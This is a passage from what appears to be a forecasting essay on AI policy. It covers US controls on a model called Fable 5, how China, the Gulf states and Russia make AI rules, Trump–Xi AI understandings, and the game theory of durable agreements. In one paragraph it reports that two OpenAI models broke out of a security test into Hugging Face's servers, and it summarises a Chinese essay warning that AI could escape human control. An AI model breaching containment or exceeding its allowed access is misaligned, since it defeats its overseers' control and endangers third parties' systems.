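| Were the controls on Fable 5 gone by 30 June? | Yes | Customers got the model back on 1 July |
| Was the framework ready by August? | An official said so | The public could not read it |

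Several news reports wrongly described the 30 days in the second row as a limit on review before *public* release. The order sets no deadline for public release, so a model could in principle stay with trusted partners indefinitely.

Traders on prediction markets faced the problem in the third row. In mid-June, prices on Kalshi implied rough probabilities of 57 per cent that Anthropic would restore access before 1 July, 67 per cent before 10 July and 75 per cent before 17 July. Access returned on 1 July, so the first event did not happen and the other two did. Traders had given only about a 10 per cent chance to the model returning between 1 and 9 July. The squared errors of the three forecasts are 0.32, 0.11 and 0.06, an average of about 0.17. That is better than the 0.25 from answering 50 per cent to everything, but all three forecasts concern the date of one event, so they amount to a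 single forecast.

Orrery's *Will Claude Fable 5 be restored for US customers by June 30?* (2026) records that on 24 June a similar market on Polymarket gave a 41 per cent chance that American customers would regain access by 30 June. They regained it a day after the deadline, so the market resolved no. A market on whether Commerce would lift its controls by 30 June would have resolved yes.

Relying on the letter's text also misled forecasters. FutureSearch gave a 40 per cent chance that Americans would get Fable 5 back separately from the wider settlement with the government, mainly because the letter restricted only foreign nationals, so Anthropic could check identities and readmit Americans on its own. That was a sound reading of the letter, but Anthropic reached an agreement with the government and Fable 5 came back for everyone at once.

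Legal wording still matters for some questions, such as whether Congress will pass a licensing statute. But a company planning a launch also needs to forecast how the government will act, such as whether it will delay or restrict a model with advanced hacking abilities. For that forecast, the 19 days that Fable 5 spent offline and the 12 days that GPT-5.6 spent in limited preview are a better starting point than section 3 of the order, and each later release of a comparable model adds another case.

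## How personal AI policy is in China, the Gulf states and Russia

Decisions in Beijing rarely leak as they do in Washington, where reporters took only days to name the people who phoned Trump before the cancelled signing ceremony. Outsiders therefore have to infer who makes China's AI policy from published drafts, dates and the behaviour of agencies. This evidence suggests Chinese agencies write most AI rules through a fairly predictable routine, while decisions about minerals, chips and the United States come suddenly. In the Gulf and Russia, rulers or their relatives launch the big AI projects, but what happens next depends heavily on whether they can get American chips.

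### Xi's power and the agencies' routine

Xi Jinping has removed or taken over many of the institutions that once limited a Chinese leader. In March 2018 the legislature abolished the two-term limit on the presidency by 2,958 votes to two. Xi also moved decisions from ministries to party commissions, and he chairs the one on cyberspace. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which writes most of the country's AI rules, is also that commission's office, so on paper it answers to him.

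Xi has also taken a visible interest in AI. Yu Xiaohui (2026), in *Accurately Grasping the Frontier of AI Development and the Competitive Landscape*, mentions a series of instructions from Xi and two study sessions on AI that he chaired for the Politburo, the party's top two dozen or so officials. At the later session, in April 2025, Xi called for faster work on AI laws and regulations. Less than three weeks later, the government published its legislative plan for the year, which gave the proposed AI law no higher priority than before. This suggests that Xi does not manage AI law-making closely.

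Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace studied where China's AI rules come from by tracing phrases in the finished texts back through agency drafts, think-tank reports, scholars' articles and state media. In *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (2023), he accepts that Xi micromanages some subjects, such as the crackdown on private tutoring, but found no sign that Xi had done so with AI rules. Xi sets a general direction, as when he said in 2018 that AI must be safe, reliable and controllable, and officials and scholars work out the rest. Nobody will adopt a rule that contradicts his stated wishes.

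Pressure from outside the leadership also changed China's rules. *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan 2024) describes how the rule on recommendation algorithms began with the party's worry that news apps were choosing what people read. In 2020 a magazine article showed how algorithms were endangering food delivery workers, and after a public outcry regulators added protections for workers to the same rule. The technology company Tencent persuaded regulators to use the term "deep synthesis" instead of the more alarming "deepfakes".

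Sheehan's evidence about Xi is partly an argument from silence. State media did not credit Xi with directing the rules, and the texts lacked the uncompromising style that Sheehan associates with Xi's interventions. Xi could still have approved or blocked something in private. The rules Sheehan studied date from 2021 to 2023 and mostly cover online content, so his findings may not apply to limits on training the most powerful models.

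For a forecaster, the useful part of the routine is the published draft:

| Subject of the rule | Draft | Final text | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | August 2021 | December 2021 | 4 months |
| Deep synthesis | January 2022 | November 2022 | 10 months |
| Generative AI | April 2023 | July 2023 | 3 months |
| Facial recognition | August 2023 | March 2025 | 19 months |
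| Labels on AI-generated content | September 2024 | March 2025 | 6 months |
| Human-like AI | December 2025 | April 2026 | 3½ months |

In January 2026, a forecaster could have used the five earlier rules to estimate the chance that the rule on human-like AI would be final by the end of June, six months after the draft. Three of the five had taken six months or less, so the base rate was 60 per cent. The rule was final by the deadline, which gives that forecast a squared error of 0.16. The table may make the process look more reliable than it is, because it would omit any draft that the CAC quietly abandoned.

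The content of a final regulation is harder to predict than whether one will follow the draft. China's 2023 draft on generative AI required chatbots' output to be "true and accurate", which no developer could guarantee. After companies and scholars objected, the final version was much less restrictive.

### One rule from draft to adoption

The rule on human-like AI covers companion chatbots, and the first signs of it appeared well before the draft. In September 2025 a Chinese standards body listed addiction to such products among the risks of AI, and Chinese policy discussions often cited the American lawsuit against Character.AI over a teenager's suicide. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration opened consultation on draft Interim Measures*, the public consultation ran from 27 December 2025 to 25 January 2026.

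A month after public comment closed on China's draft rules for AI companions, *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them* (Singer and Sheehan, 2026) assessed what might change. The draft defined them loosely enough to cover nearly every chatbot, but Singer and Sheehan thought the CAC was unlikely to apply the rules that broadly. One clause required companies to get each user's separate consent before training models on their conversations. Applying that clause to the whole industry would have hurt China's ability to compete with the United States, and officials presumably knew this.

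The CAC and four other agencies published the final rule on 10 April, and it took effect on 15 July.

| | Draft | Final rule | Was it foreseeable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Services covered | AI that simulates human traits and interacts emotionally | Only *sustained* emotional interaction | Yes, Singer and Sheehan expected a narrower scope |
| Children | Could use AI companions with a guardian's permission | May not have virtual relatives or partners | Hardly, although China already limited children's gaming |
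| Size at which a company must report a security assessment | 1 million registered or 100,000 monthly users | The same | Yes, by assuming no change |
| Who issued it | The CAC alone | Five agencies | Yes, earlier rules had also gained signatories |

China's final rule on human-like AI interaction services exempts customer service, work assistants and study tools unless they involve sustained emotional interaction (Hong Kong China News Agency, *China Implements Measures on Human-like AI Interaction Services*, 2026). Mayer Brown (2026) gives the draft's thresholds for security assessments. *In Force Today: Human-like AI Must Not Replace Humans* (Zhang and Cai, 2026) gives the final thresholds and reports the ban on virtual relatives and partners for children.

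Singer and Sheehan did well on the question that mattered most to the industry by considering what officials wanted and what companies could bear, without guessing at Xi's opinion. The ban for children shows the limits of this approach, because a forecaster who had learned from the 2023 rule that Chinese regulators soften their drafts would have missed a clause that became stricter.

Enforcement is less certain. Zhang Ying (2026) points out in *From "Functional Drift" to "Cost Pressure"* that people can become emotionally dependent on a general chatbot too, so a distinction between types of service may not work in practice. Much will depend on technical standards. Hong Yanqing, a legal scholar who helps draft them, has proposed treating a conversation as emotional if it meets two of three tests: the system is detecting the user's emotions, the result affects its answers, and it replies in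 a structured, empathetic style. The standards committee's work is therefore useful for forecasting which products the rule will cover, though a forecaster who believed that Xi decided everything would be unlikely to follow it.

### The AI law that keeps being announced

China's comprehensive AI law has moved much more slowly. The State Council, China's cabinet, announced in June 2023 that it would begin preparing a draft that year. Some observers concluded in 2025 that the government had dropped the law. Trivium China's *Still no timeline for an AI Law* (2025) reported more cautiously that the law had not advanced in the State Council's plan. The legislature's 2025 plan still listed AI legislation for preliminary review, according to BABL AI's *China's National People's Congress Proposes Comprehensive AI Law to Support National Development*.

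China Daily's *China plans to revise Cybersecurity Law to address challenges imposed by AI* (2025) reports that lawmakers planned to deal with AI by amending an existing law. They passed the amendment that October.

On 3 November 2026 an official at the National Development and Reform Commission, China's planning agency, said that the country would speed up "foundational, comprehensive" AI legislation and set safety standards for an AI system's whole life. Caixin's *China Will Speed Up Comprehensive AI Legislation* (2026) notes that the justice minister had promised in the spring to speed up work on AI legislation, and that China still had no national AI law. MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* reports that the State Council had already included the same goal in its plan for the year. National Law Review's *China's 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026)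 dates that plan to 11 May. The November statement mostly repeated earlier commitments, so a forecaster who had raised the odds of a national AI law in May had little reason to raise them again.

The legislature did not pass the law in the three full years after the 2023 announcement. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard rule of thumb, estimates the chance that it will pass in the next year by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to that record, which gives (0 + 1) / (3 + 2), or 20 per cent. Renewed official interest is a reason to go higher. But the legislature normally reads a bill three times, often months apart, so a forecaster should probably stay near 20 per cent until the first reading.

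Sheehan's description of Chinese ministries as competitive and quarrelsome fits the delay in China's AI law better than the idea of a bureaucracy following a timetable or a leader who personally wants the law. Such a bureaucracy would have produced a draft sooner, and such a leader could surely have had the law by now. The delay could equally be deliberate, since the government can regulate one product at a time without committing itself to a single law.

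### What the *Qiushi* essay signals

On 16 November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *How to Respond to the Real-World Challenges of Global AI Governance* (Qing Yuan, 2026), which warned that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints. The article said that in an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, these models might develop goals that people did not intend and could even threaten human survival. Sheehan called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026).

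Foreign readers could easily take the essay for a message from Xi, because Qing presents it as an explanation of a speech Xi gave in July at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. One of the speech's four points was to strengthen awareness of risk and keep AI safe and controllable. But the essay's warning about survival is one sentence long and follows longer passages on deepfakes, attacks on power grids and autonomous weapons. Qing also complains at length that "individual countries" use export controls to split the AI industry and exclude poorer states. As jacquesthibs notes, Qing does not call for slower AI development, and some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view.

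The change was also less sudden than it looked. In July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a security test and into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Within days, Zhong Yan wrote in *Who Takes the Blame if AI Gets out of Control?* (2026), on *Qiushi*'s website, that more and more people saw loss of control as a real risk. In September, The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported that Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of the dangers that worried researchers at Anthropic.

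Yet Beijing also dismissed the AI industry's proposal for a slowdown as fearmongering, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026). A government can fear losing control of AI and still suspect that a foreign proposal to slow down is meant to keep it behind. The essay is therefore a good reason to expect more Chinese interest in talks about AI risk and in technical safety standards, but a weak reason to expect limits on training Chinese models.

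### Abrupt decisions outside the routine

Xi's best-known interventions look different from the CAC's rule-making. In November 2020 regulators stopped the financial company Ant Group's initial public offering, which would have been the largest in history, two days before it was due. Its founder, Jack Ma, had criticised regulators in a speech ten days earlier, and Sheehan attributes the decision to Xi. In July 2021 the government barred tutoring companies from making a profit on core school subjects, which destroyed most of the value of a multibillion-dollar industry.

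This campaign against technology companies also affected an AI rule, so the two kinds of decision-making are not entirely separate. Sheehan found that during the crackdown, regulators added clauses against price discrimination and unfair competition to the rule on recommendation algorithms. A forecaster who considered only the draft's original purpose, controlling the news, would not have predicted these clauses.

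The zero-COVID policy, which Sheehan says Xi tied directly to himself, shows how a leader's long consistency can mislead observers. Xi defended the policy at the party congress in October 2022 and gave no hint that it would end. On 7 December, 52 days after the congress opened, the government abandoned most of it following protests in several cities. Someone who studied Xi's statements would have forecast at least another winter of lockdowns. The speed at which the virus was spreading and the cost of the lockdowns were better reasons to expect a change. Xi's personal commitment probably helped keep the policy in place for so long, but circumstances explain its end better than his known beliefs do.

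### Rare earths and other minerals

China has a near-monopoly on refining several minerals that chipmakers and defence companies need, and it has increasingly used export controls on them against the United States. Kozlowskyj (2026), in *Trump Reverses US AI Chip Export Policy to China*, dates the start of this to July 2023. The timing of several later steps was strikingly regular:

| American measure | Chinese response | Days between |
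|---|---|---|
| 17 October 2023: wider limits on chips and equipment | Export licences for graphite | 3 |
| 2 December 2024: limits on memory chips and more equipment | Ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States | 1 |
| 2 April 2025: tariffs on most of the world | Export licences for seven rare earths | 2 |
| 30 September 2025: Affiliates Rule | Much broader rare-earth controls | 9 |

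These pairs are picked with hindsight, and not every American measure brought such a response. After the first broad chip limits in October 2022, China took nine months to restrict any minerals. But by autumn 2025, a forecaster had good reason to expect China to retaliate within days of a major new American control.

The scale of the response was harder to foresee. On 9 October 2025 the Ministry of Commerce claimed control over foreign-made goods in which Chinese rare earths accounted for as little as 0.1 per cent of the value. It also said it would decide case by case on exports for advanced chips and for AI with military uses. The next day Trump threatened an extra 100 per cent tariff. He met Xi on 30 October, and on 7 November China suspended the controls for a year.

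China's most sweeping export control on the AI industry lasted 29 days, less than the 41 days of the American rule that provoked it. It counts as a reversal by the definition used for American chip controls. It was imposed and ended through ministry announcements, so on paper it looked like routine regulation. Nobody has published a record of who ordered it. Xi almost certainly approved a measure that risked a trade war, but officials could have written it months earlier and kept it ready, so the speed alone doesn't prove that he acted on impulse.

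### Refusing Nvidia's chips

In the most awkward case for American forecasters, Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying chips that Washington was willing to sell. On 31 July 2025, 17 days after Nvidia announced that it could sell the H20 in China again, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) summoned the company to explain alleged security flaws in the chip. In August, officials urged Chinese firms to avoid it, particularly for government work. In September, they told large technology companies to stop buying another chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market.

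According to press reports, Lutnick's remark about getting Chinese developers "addicted" offended senior Chinese officials. If so, China's reaction was partly personal, though its long-standing policy of technological self-reliance favored the same response.

When Trump announced in December 2025 that he would allow sales of the far more powerful H200, he wrote that Xi had "responded positively". Kozlowskyj reports that by February, Chinese customs officers had orders to block the chip and officials had warned companies not to buy it unless necessary. This hurt Chinese companies, which had already ordered more than two million of the chips. Huawei's best alternative reached only 60 to 70 per cent of the H200's capability and was available in much smaller numbers.

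Washington then cleared about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy up to 75,000 chips each, or about 750,000 in total. In July 2026 an American trade official said that very few had arrived, and in September, according to Stan, Chinese customs was still blocking them.

Kozlowskyj's forecast shows how hard it is to give such an obstacle enough weight. Kozlowskyj recognised that China might refuse the chips, but still judged it "highly likely" that the American decision would significantly narrow the gap in computing power within twelve months. Seven months later, few of the chips had reached China. The H20 episode was the better guide, because it showed that Beijing was willing to give up computing power its own companies wanted.

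China broke no commitment by refusing the chips, because it had never promised to buy them. That hardly mattered for forecasting the effects of Trump's announcement, since the announcement and the American regulation both went through but implementation failed in China. Xi's reported reaction was of little help to forecasters either. He may have been polite, changed his mind or let agencies keep pursuing self-reliance, and the public evidence fits all three.

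### The Emirates and Saudi Arabia

The Gulf's ruling families are openly involved in AI. The Abu Dhabi company G42 leads much of the United Arab Emirates' work on AI, and its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is the country's national security adviser and the president's brother. In Saudi Arabia, Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman launched the state AI company Humain in May 2025 and chairs it.

The Emirati promise to drop Chinese suppliers is the clearest test of whether such announcements lead to action. In December 2023 G42's chief executive said the company would phase out Chinese hardware to keep its American partners. By February 2024 its investment arm had sold its stakes in Chinese companies, including TikTok's owner, ByteDance. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 that April. G42 thus quickly kept at least the visible part of its promise and received Microsoft's investment in return.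 It is much harder for outsiders to check what equipment remains in its data centres.

Chip deals took longer. When Trump visited Abu Dhabi in May 2025, the two governments announced a campus for AI data centres that would eventually draw five gigawatts, as much as several large power stations produce. Press reports described a plan for 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, about 100,000 of them for G42. Six months later, in November, the Commerce Department authorised up to 35,000 chips for G42, about a third of its reported annual share, and the same number for Humain.

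The delay came from Washington, where officials worried that the technology might reach China. A forecaster who knew the Emirati president's intentions would have known that the country wanted the chips, but not when it would get them. The Saudi and Emirati allocations were identical, even though The Loop describes leadership as more personal in Saudi Arabia. At this stage, American licensing seems to have mattered more than any difference in how the two countries are ruled.

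Saudi investment pledges deserve more scepticism. In January 2025 the crown prince promised to invest $600 billion in the United States over four years, and in November he raised the figure to almost $1 trillion, which is close to Saudi Arabia's annual GDP. When Trump visited Saudi Arabia in May 2017, the two governments announced $110 billion in arms deals, but by October 2018 the Saudis had signed for only about $14.5 billion, or 13 per cent. One arms package is weak evidence about AI investment, and later signatures could have raised the share, but 13 per cent is a better starting point for a forecast than the full amount pledged.

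### Russia

Vladimir Putin said in 2017 that whoever leads in AI would "become the ruler of the world". He approved a national AI strategy by decree in October 2019, after the state-controlled bank Sberbank had done much of the drafting. He approved a revised version in February 2024. His goals of domestic models, more computing power and less dependence on the West have been easy to predict because he keeps stating them.

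The results of Putin's AI policy depend on chips and programmers, which he cannot secure by decree. Russia's revised strategy set a target of at least one exaflop (a billion billion calculations a second) of supercomputing power for AI by 2030, a roughly fourteenfold increase from 0.073 in 2022. But the invasion of Ukraine had led the United States and its allies to cut off sales of advanced chips to Russia, and many of the country's programmers had left. Around the end of 2024, Putin instructed the government and Sberbank to cooperate with China on AI. This was a sensible response to the shortage, but it made Russia more dependent on China.

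Putin's decision to invade Ukraine therefore did more to limit Russian AI than any of his AI decrees did to advance it. A forecaster who studied only his statements on technology would have understood his aims but mispredicted the outcome. It is also hard to tell how much of the strategy was his own, since Sberbank has obvious commercial reasons to want state support for AI, and we can't tell from Putin's signature whether he changed any of the text.

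### Which decisions are personal

The table sorts AI decisions by how the leader appears to take part. The entries for China's routine rules are based on published drafts, while most of the others are inferences from timing, titles and public statements.

| | Mostly routine | Probably settled by the leader or a small circle | Hard to tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Rules on content, labels and chatbots | General direction; large-scale retaliation against the United States | Refusal of Nvidia's chips; delay of the AI law |
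| United Arab Emirates | Day-to-day compliance with American licences | Choice between American and Chinese partners; large investments | How far G42 has removed Chinese hardware |
| Saudi Arabia | Humain's ordinary purchases | Creation of Humain; investment pledges | Which pledges have money behind them |
| Russia | Technical standards and small grants | National goals; the turn to China | Sberbank's influence on the strategy |

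The evidence is uneven. Sheehan and others have traced several Chinese rules in detail, but on subjects where the government publishes drafts and tolerates debate. The decisions that foreigners most want to predict are also the most secret. There seems to be no comparable research on how the Gulf states or Russia write AI policy, so those rows rely on a handful of prominent announcements. This creates a bias, because rulers put their names on the deals that matter and rarely on those that officials quietly handle or drop.

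A better test would compare decisions the leader is known to have taken part in with similar ones he stayed out of. Chinese state media sometimes report that Xi personally directed a policy, as they did with zero-COVID, and researchers could use those reports to sort AI decisions before looking at how long each lasted. The results could still be biased, since state media may credit Xi with successes and attribute failures to the ministries.

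## Whether AI agreements made between leaders can last

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 and discussed AI each time. Both governments say they agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, and the US government says they also agreed that humans must take part in major military decisions. Neither government has published a treaty containing these commitments or announced a way to check the other side's compliance. If the commitments last only as long as Trump and Xi get on, other governments and companies can't safely plan around them.

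### The three Trump–Xi meetings of 2026

| | Beijing, 14–15 May | Washington, 24–25 September | Shenzhen, 19 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result on AI | Discussion of shared safety standards; a plan for official talks | A regular AI dialogue; a channel for AI incidents | Humans to take part in major military decisions |
| Legal form | No signed text on AI | Separate statements by each government | A spoken understanding |
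| American account | Chip controls did not come up | A dialogue and channel on "super intelligence" | AI may not act alone in major military actions |
| Chinese account | A new relationship of "strategic stability" | The same dialogue and channel, on "AI" | AI should stay under human control |
| Means of checking | None | None announced | None announced |
| Progress since | First round of talks in September | Next round due in November; staffing of the channel still unclear on 17 November | No explanation of how it would work by 28 November |

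The two leaders agreed in Beijing to start talks between their governments, but their meeting seemed to produce little else. Stan found that it produced no agreement on AI, and the Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) counted few major new deals of any kind. By July, officials were planning a first round of talks before Xi's visit to Washington, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported on 21 September that the talks had taken place. An unsigned promise had led to talks in about four months, even though Chinese commentators quoted by Asia Times (2026) thought Washington wanted them only because it feared losing the AI race.

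In September the two governments described the incident channel in nearly identical terms (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). The White House said the next exchange would occur "by November 2026", and China's State Council said "in November 2026". The White House also said the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese statement still called it AI. A similar disagreement over what counts as an "incident" would be harmful, unlike this one over the name.

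The channel may depend less on the two leaders than the summit suggested. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy point out in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that American officials announced plans for it before Trump and Xi met. Trump posted that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is" (The Business Times, *'Under human control'*, 2026), so he was hardly the channel's main supporter.

On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods of testing advanced models before release and to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes.

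The evidence for the Shenzhen understanding is mostly a television interview. Bessent told CNBC the next day that the leaders had agreed that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump* (2026), Xi calls for cooperation against AI's risks and for keeping AI under human control, but the account does not mention military decisions or a new round of the AI dialogue. Xi's words are compatible with Bessent's, but in a dispute Beijing could point out that its own record contains no promise about military AI. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that more than a week after the meeting, neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

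On the day he met Xi, Trump also told Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States would not allow others to "control and stifle" AI. Reports of his exact words differ. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) quotes him as opposing "any form of robust regulation", while the Turkish agency Anadolu translates the phrase as "globalist regulation". If he opposes only "globalist" rules, he could still accept strict American ones or a deal with China alone, but he would accept neither if he opposes all "robust" regulation. In either case, he seems willing to agree to a hotline and a general principle, but not to an international body that limits what American companies build.

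### The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons

The Shenzhen understanding resembles one Joe Biden and Xi reached in Lima on 16 November 2024, when they affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. That was not a treaty either, and it had no inspections. But both governments reported it, and it covered a single, clearly defined decision.

Bessent's version is broader and vaguer. In one interview he described it as covering "any military decisions" that AI makes, then only major military actions, and then the launch of a major operation. An air-defence system that fires at incoming missiles without human approval would probably violate the broadest version but not the narrowest. The word "involved" is also vague, because an officer who approves a thousand targets at once is involved in attacking each of them.

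Biden left office 65 days after the Lima meeting, and neither government is known to have disowned the statement since. That is weak evidence that leaders' promises last, because neither country had an obvious reason to let software launch its nuclear weapons and so gave up almost nothing by keeping the promise. Armed forces have much stronger reasons to automate drones and missile defence, where waiting for a human to decide can mean losing.

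The previous AI dialogue between the US and China is a warning that agreements between leaders may not last. Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to hold government talks about AI. Officials met in Geneva in May 2024 but did not hold a second round before Biden left office. If Trump's and Xi's officials meet again after their September round, their dialogue will have outlasted that one.

### The hawk's advantage

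Some people expect more from strong leaders with a record of confrontation. In 1972 Richard Nixon, a lifelong anti-communist, went to China and began to repair relations, which a president with a softer reputation might not have dared to do. Voters know less about foreign affairs than their president does, so they judge whether a concession is wise partly by who makes it. They may suspect that a dove would have made peace in any circumstances, but they know a hawk dislikes concessions and infer that one a hawk makes must be worthwhile.

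In *Hawks, Doves, and Peace* (2019), Michaela Mattes and Jessica Weeks ran survey experiments in which they described a president to Americans, varying whether the president was a hawk or a dove and whether the president sought better relations with a rival. Respondents reacted more favorably to conciliation when it came from a hawk. They had more confidence in the policy and also saw the hawk as more moderate. The advantage remained whether the effort succeeded or failed. However, the presidents were imaginary, and real voters also hear from the opposition, the press and companies that stand to lose money.

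Goldfien (2025), in *To Agree or Not to Agree*, argues that doves have the advantage in making peace when they lead autocracies, while hawks have it in democracies. A leader needs to be willing to make peace and able to get it accepted at home. Doves are more willing, but hawks are better at getting it accepted. Willingness matters more in an autocracy because the leader doesn't have to win over voters. This should apply even where a ruling party restrains the autocrat, because senior party officials usually know a good deal about foreign affairs and don't need to judge a deal by the leader's reputation. The most promising pair of leaders is therefore a democratic hawk and an autocratic dove.

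Goldfien supports this with two cases. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev wound down the Cold War, and Menachem Begin of Israel and Anwar Sadat of Egypt made peace in the late 1970s. The two rivalries differed in most other ways. Egypt and Israel shared a border and disputed territory, unlike the superpowers, and Sadat was a personalist dictator, while other Soviet leaders could restrain Gorbachev. The same pairing worked in both circumstances, which is useful evidence, but forecasters cannot use two successes to estimate how often such pairs fail.

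Trump fits the role of democratic hawk fairly well. He escalated a trade war with China in 2025, and he is so hostile to AI regulation that voters who share his view might trust him if he accepted a limit. Xi is harder to place because he talks about AI like a dove, but his government responded to the American tariffs with export controls on rare earths. If Xi is really a hawk, an agreement between the two is less likely to last, according to Goldfien's theory.

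This advantage has mattered little so far because the AI understandings of 2026 did not need anyone's approval. It would matter a great deal if Trump sought a treaty, which needs 67 Senate votes when every senator votes. In *The Ratification Premium* (2018), Kreps, Saunders and Schultz argue that dovish presidents have to make larger concessions to win those votes. Barack Obama, for instance, promised about $85 billion over ten years for the nuclear weapons complex while seeking approval of the New START arms treaty with Russia. But an advantage in making a deal does not ensure that the deal lasts, and neither the survey experiments nor Goldfien's theory predicts what the next president will do.

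### Three arms agreements and how they fared

Sceptics reply that a deal between two leaders ends when one of them leaves or they fall out. Earlier agreements on weapons suggest that this is partly right:

| | Iran nuclear deal | INF Treaty | Libya's disarmament |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed | July 2015 | December 1987 | December 2003 |
| Legal form | Unsigned political commitment | Treaty, approved 93–5 by the Senate | Libyan announcement after secret talks with Washington and London |
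| Means of checking | International inspectors | On-site inspections until 2001 | International inspectors; removal of equipment |
| Outcome | The United States left in May 2018 | The United States left in August 2019 | Libya gave up its nuclear programme; rebels backed by NATO overthrew its leader in 2011 |

Good verification did not save the Iran nuclear deal, which one of the two main American parties wanted to end. The deal traded limits on Iran's nuclear programme for relief from sanctions. Inspectors repeatedly found that Iran was keeping to the main limits, but Trump withdrew anyway, less than 16 months after he replaced Obama. Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019. The deal had been politically weak in Washington from the start. In September 2015, 58 of the 100 senators voted to move ahead with a resolution rejecting it, two short of the number they needed.

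Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned a whole class of land-based missiles. Within about four years both men were out of power and the Soviet Union no longer existed, yet the treaty lasted until 2019. Ratification, inspections and the destruction of 2,692 missiles by 1991 all helped, the last because a later leader who wanted the missiles back would have had to build new ones. The treaty also survived partly by luck, because Russia could barely afford its existing forces for much of the 1990s and so had little reason to cheat. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned missile, and Trump eventually withdrew from the treaty without needing a Senate vote.

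Libya's leader, Muammar Gaddafi, gave up his nuclear programme in return for better relations with the West. The United States restored full diplomatic ties in 2006. Five years later, NATO aircraft supported the uprising in which rebels killed him. Western governments had not promised to protect him from a revolt, and they acted after he attacked his own people, so they did not clearly break the bargain. North Korea nonetheless cited Libya as a reason to keep its own weapons. Any government asked to give up something permanently, such as a stock of advanced chips, may worry that the other side will later break its promises.

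Inspectors missed something in Libya, too. After Gaddafi fell, the new authorities found chemical weapons that he had not declared.

Sadat's peace with Israel is the best evidence that a personal deal can outlast the leader who made it. Assassins killed him in October 1981, two and a half years after he signed the treaty, and his successors have kept it. They had good reasons to, because Egypt recovered the Sinai Peninsula and has received large amounts of American aid. As with changes of leader in general, the treaty's survival depended on whether the next government still benefited from it.

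### When cooperation pays

Game theory offers a way to work out how unreliable a partner can be before an agreement stops being worth keeping. Suppose the United States and China agree to limit some military use of AI, and each decides in every round whether to comply or cheat. The payoffs are invented:

| | China complies | China cheats |
|---|---|---|
| United States complies | 3 each | US 0, China 5 |
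| United States cheats | US 5, China 0 | 1 each |

In a single round, each side does better by cheating, whatever the other side does. If the game continues, a side that cheats gets 5 once, but the other side then stops cooperating and both get 1 in every later round.

Two numbers determine whether that threat is enough. The discount factor *d* is how much a side values the next round compared with this one, so at *d* = 0.9 a payoff of 10 next round is worth 9 now. The second number, *h*, is the chance in each round that the deal collapses even though nobody has cheated, perhaps because a new president dislikes it or the two countries quarrel over Taiwan. Future cooperation is both discounted and dependent on the deal surviving, so each later round has a weight of *d*(1 − *h*) relative to the one before.

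Compared with no deal, complying brings 2 extra points in every round the deal lasts, which add up to 2 / (1 − *d*(1 − *h*)). Cheating brings 4 extra points, but only once. Complying is at least as good if

2 / (1 − d(1 − h)) ≥ 4, which means d(1 − h) ≥ 0.5

At *d* = 0.9, cooperation can hold as long as *h* is below about 0.44. That limit is surprisingly high if a round lasts a year. Cooperation can hold even if a partner has a 30 per cent chance of abandoning the deal each year, because 0.9 × 0.7 is 0.63, which is above the required 0.5.

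Cooperation is harder to sustain when both leaders are unreliable. If each has an independent 30 per cent chance of abandoning the deal in a given year, the chance that it survives the year is 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.49. Multiplying by 0.9 gives 0.44, which is too low for cooperation to hold. At 25 per cent each, the result is 0.51, which is just enough. Two strong leaders may therefore have less reason than two bureaucracies to keep a deal, even if they reach one more easily.

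Larger gains from cheating also make cooperation harder. If cheating brings 9 points instead of 5, *d*(1 − *h*) has to be at least 0.75, so at *d* = 0.9 the risk of collapse must stay below 17 per cent. If it brings 21 points, *d*(1 − *h*) has to be at least 0.9, so at the same *d* even a tiny risk of collapse is too much. This is the main reason to doubt that the result applies to limits on frontier AI. A government that expects a lead in AI to be decisive would see an enormous gain from cheating, and might also expect to become too strong for the other side to punish.

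Meeting the condition does not guarantee cooperation. Two governments that expect each other to cheat will both cheat, whatever the value of *h*. The game also treats each country as one player with fixed interests, but a president may gain from a deal that the armed forces dislike, and a leader close to leaving office may care little about later rounds.

### Designing an agreement for an unreliable partner

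The calculation above assumes that each side always finds out when the other cheats. If there is only a probability *p* of catching a cheat in each round, a cheat can expect to collect the higher payoff for longer, and the condition becomes *d*(1 − *h*) ≥ 1 / (1 + *p*). With *d* still at 0.9:

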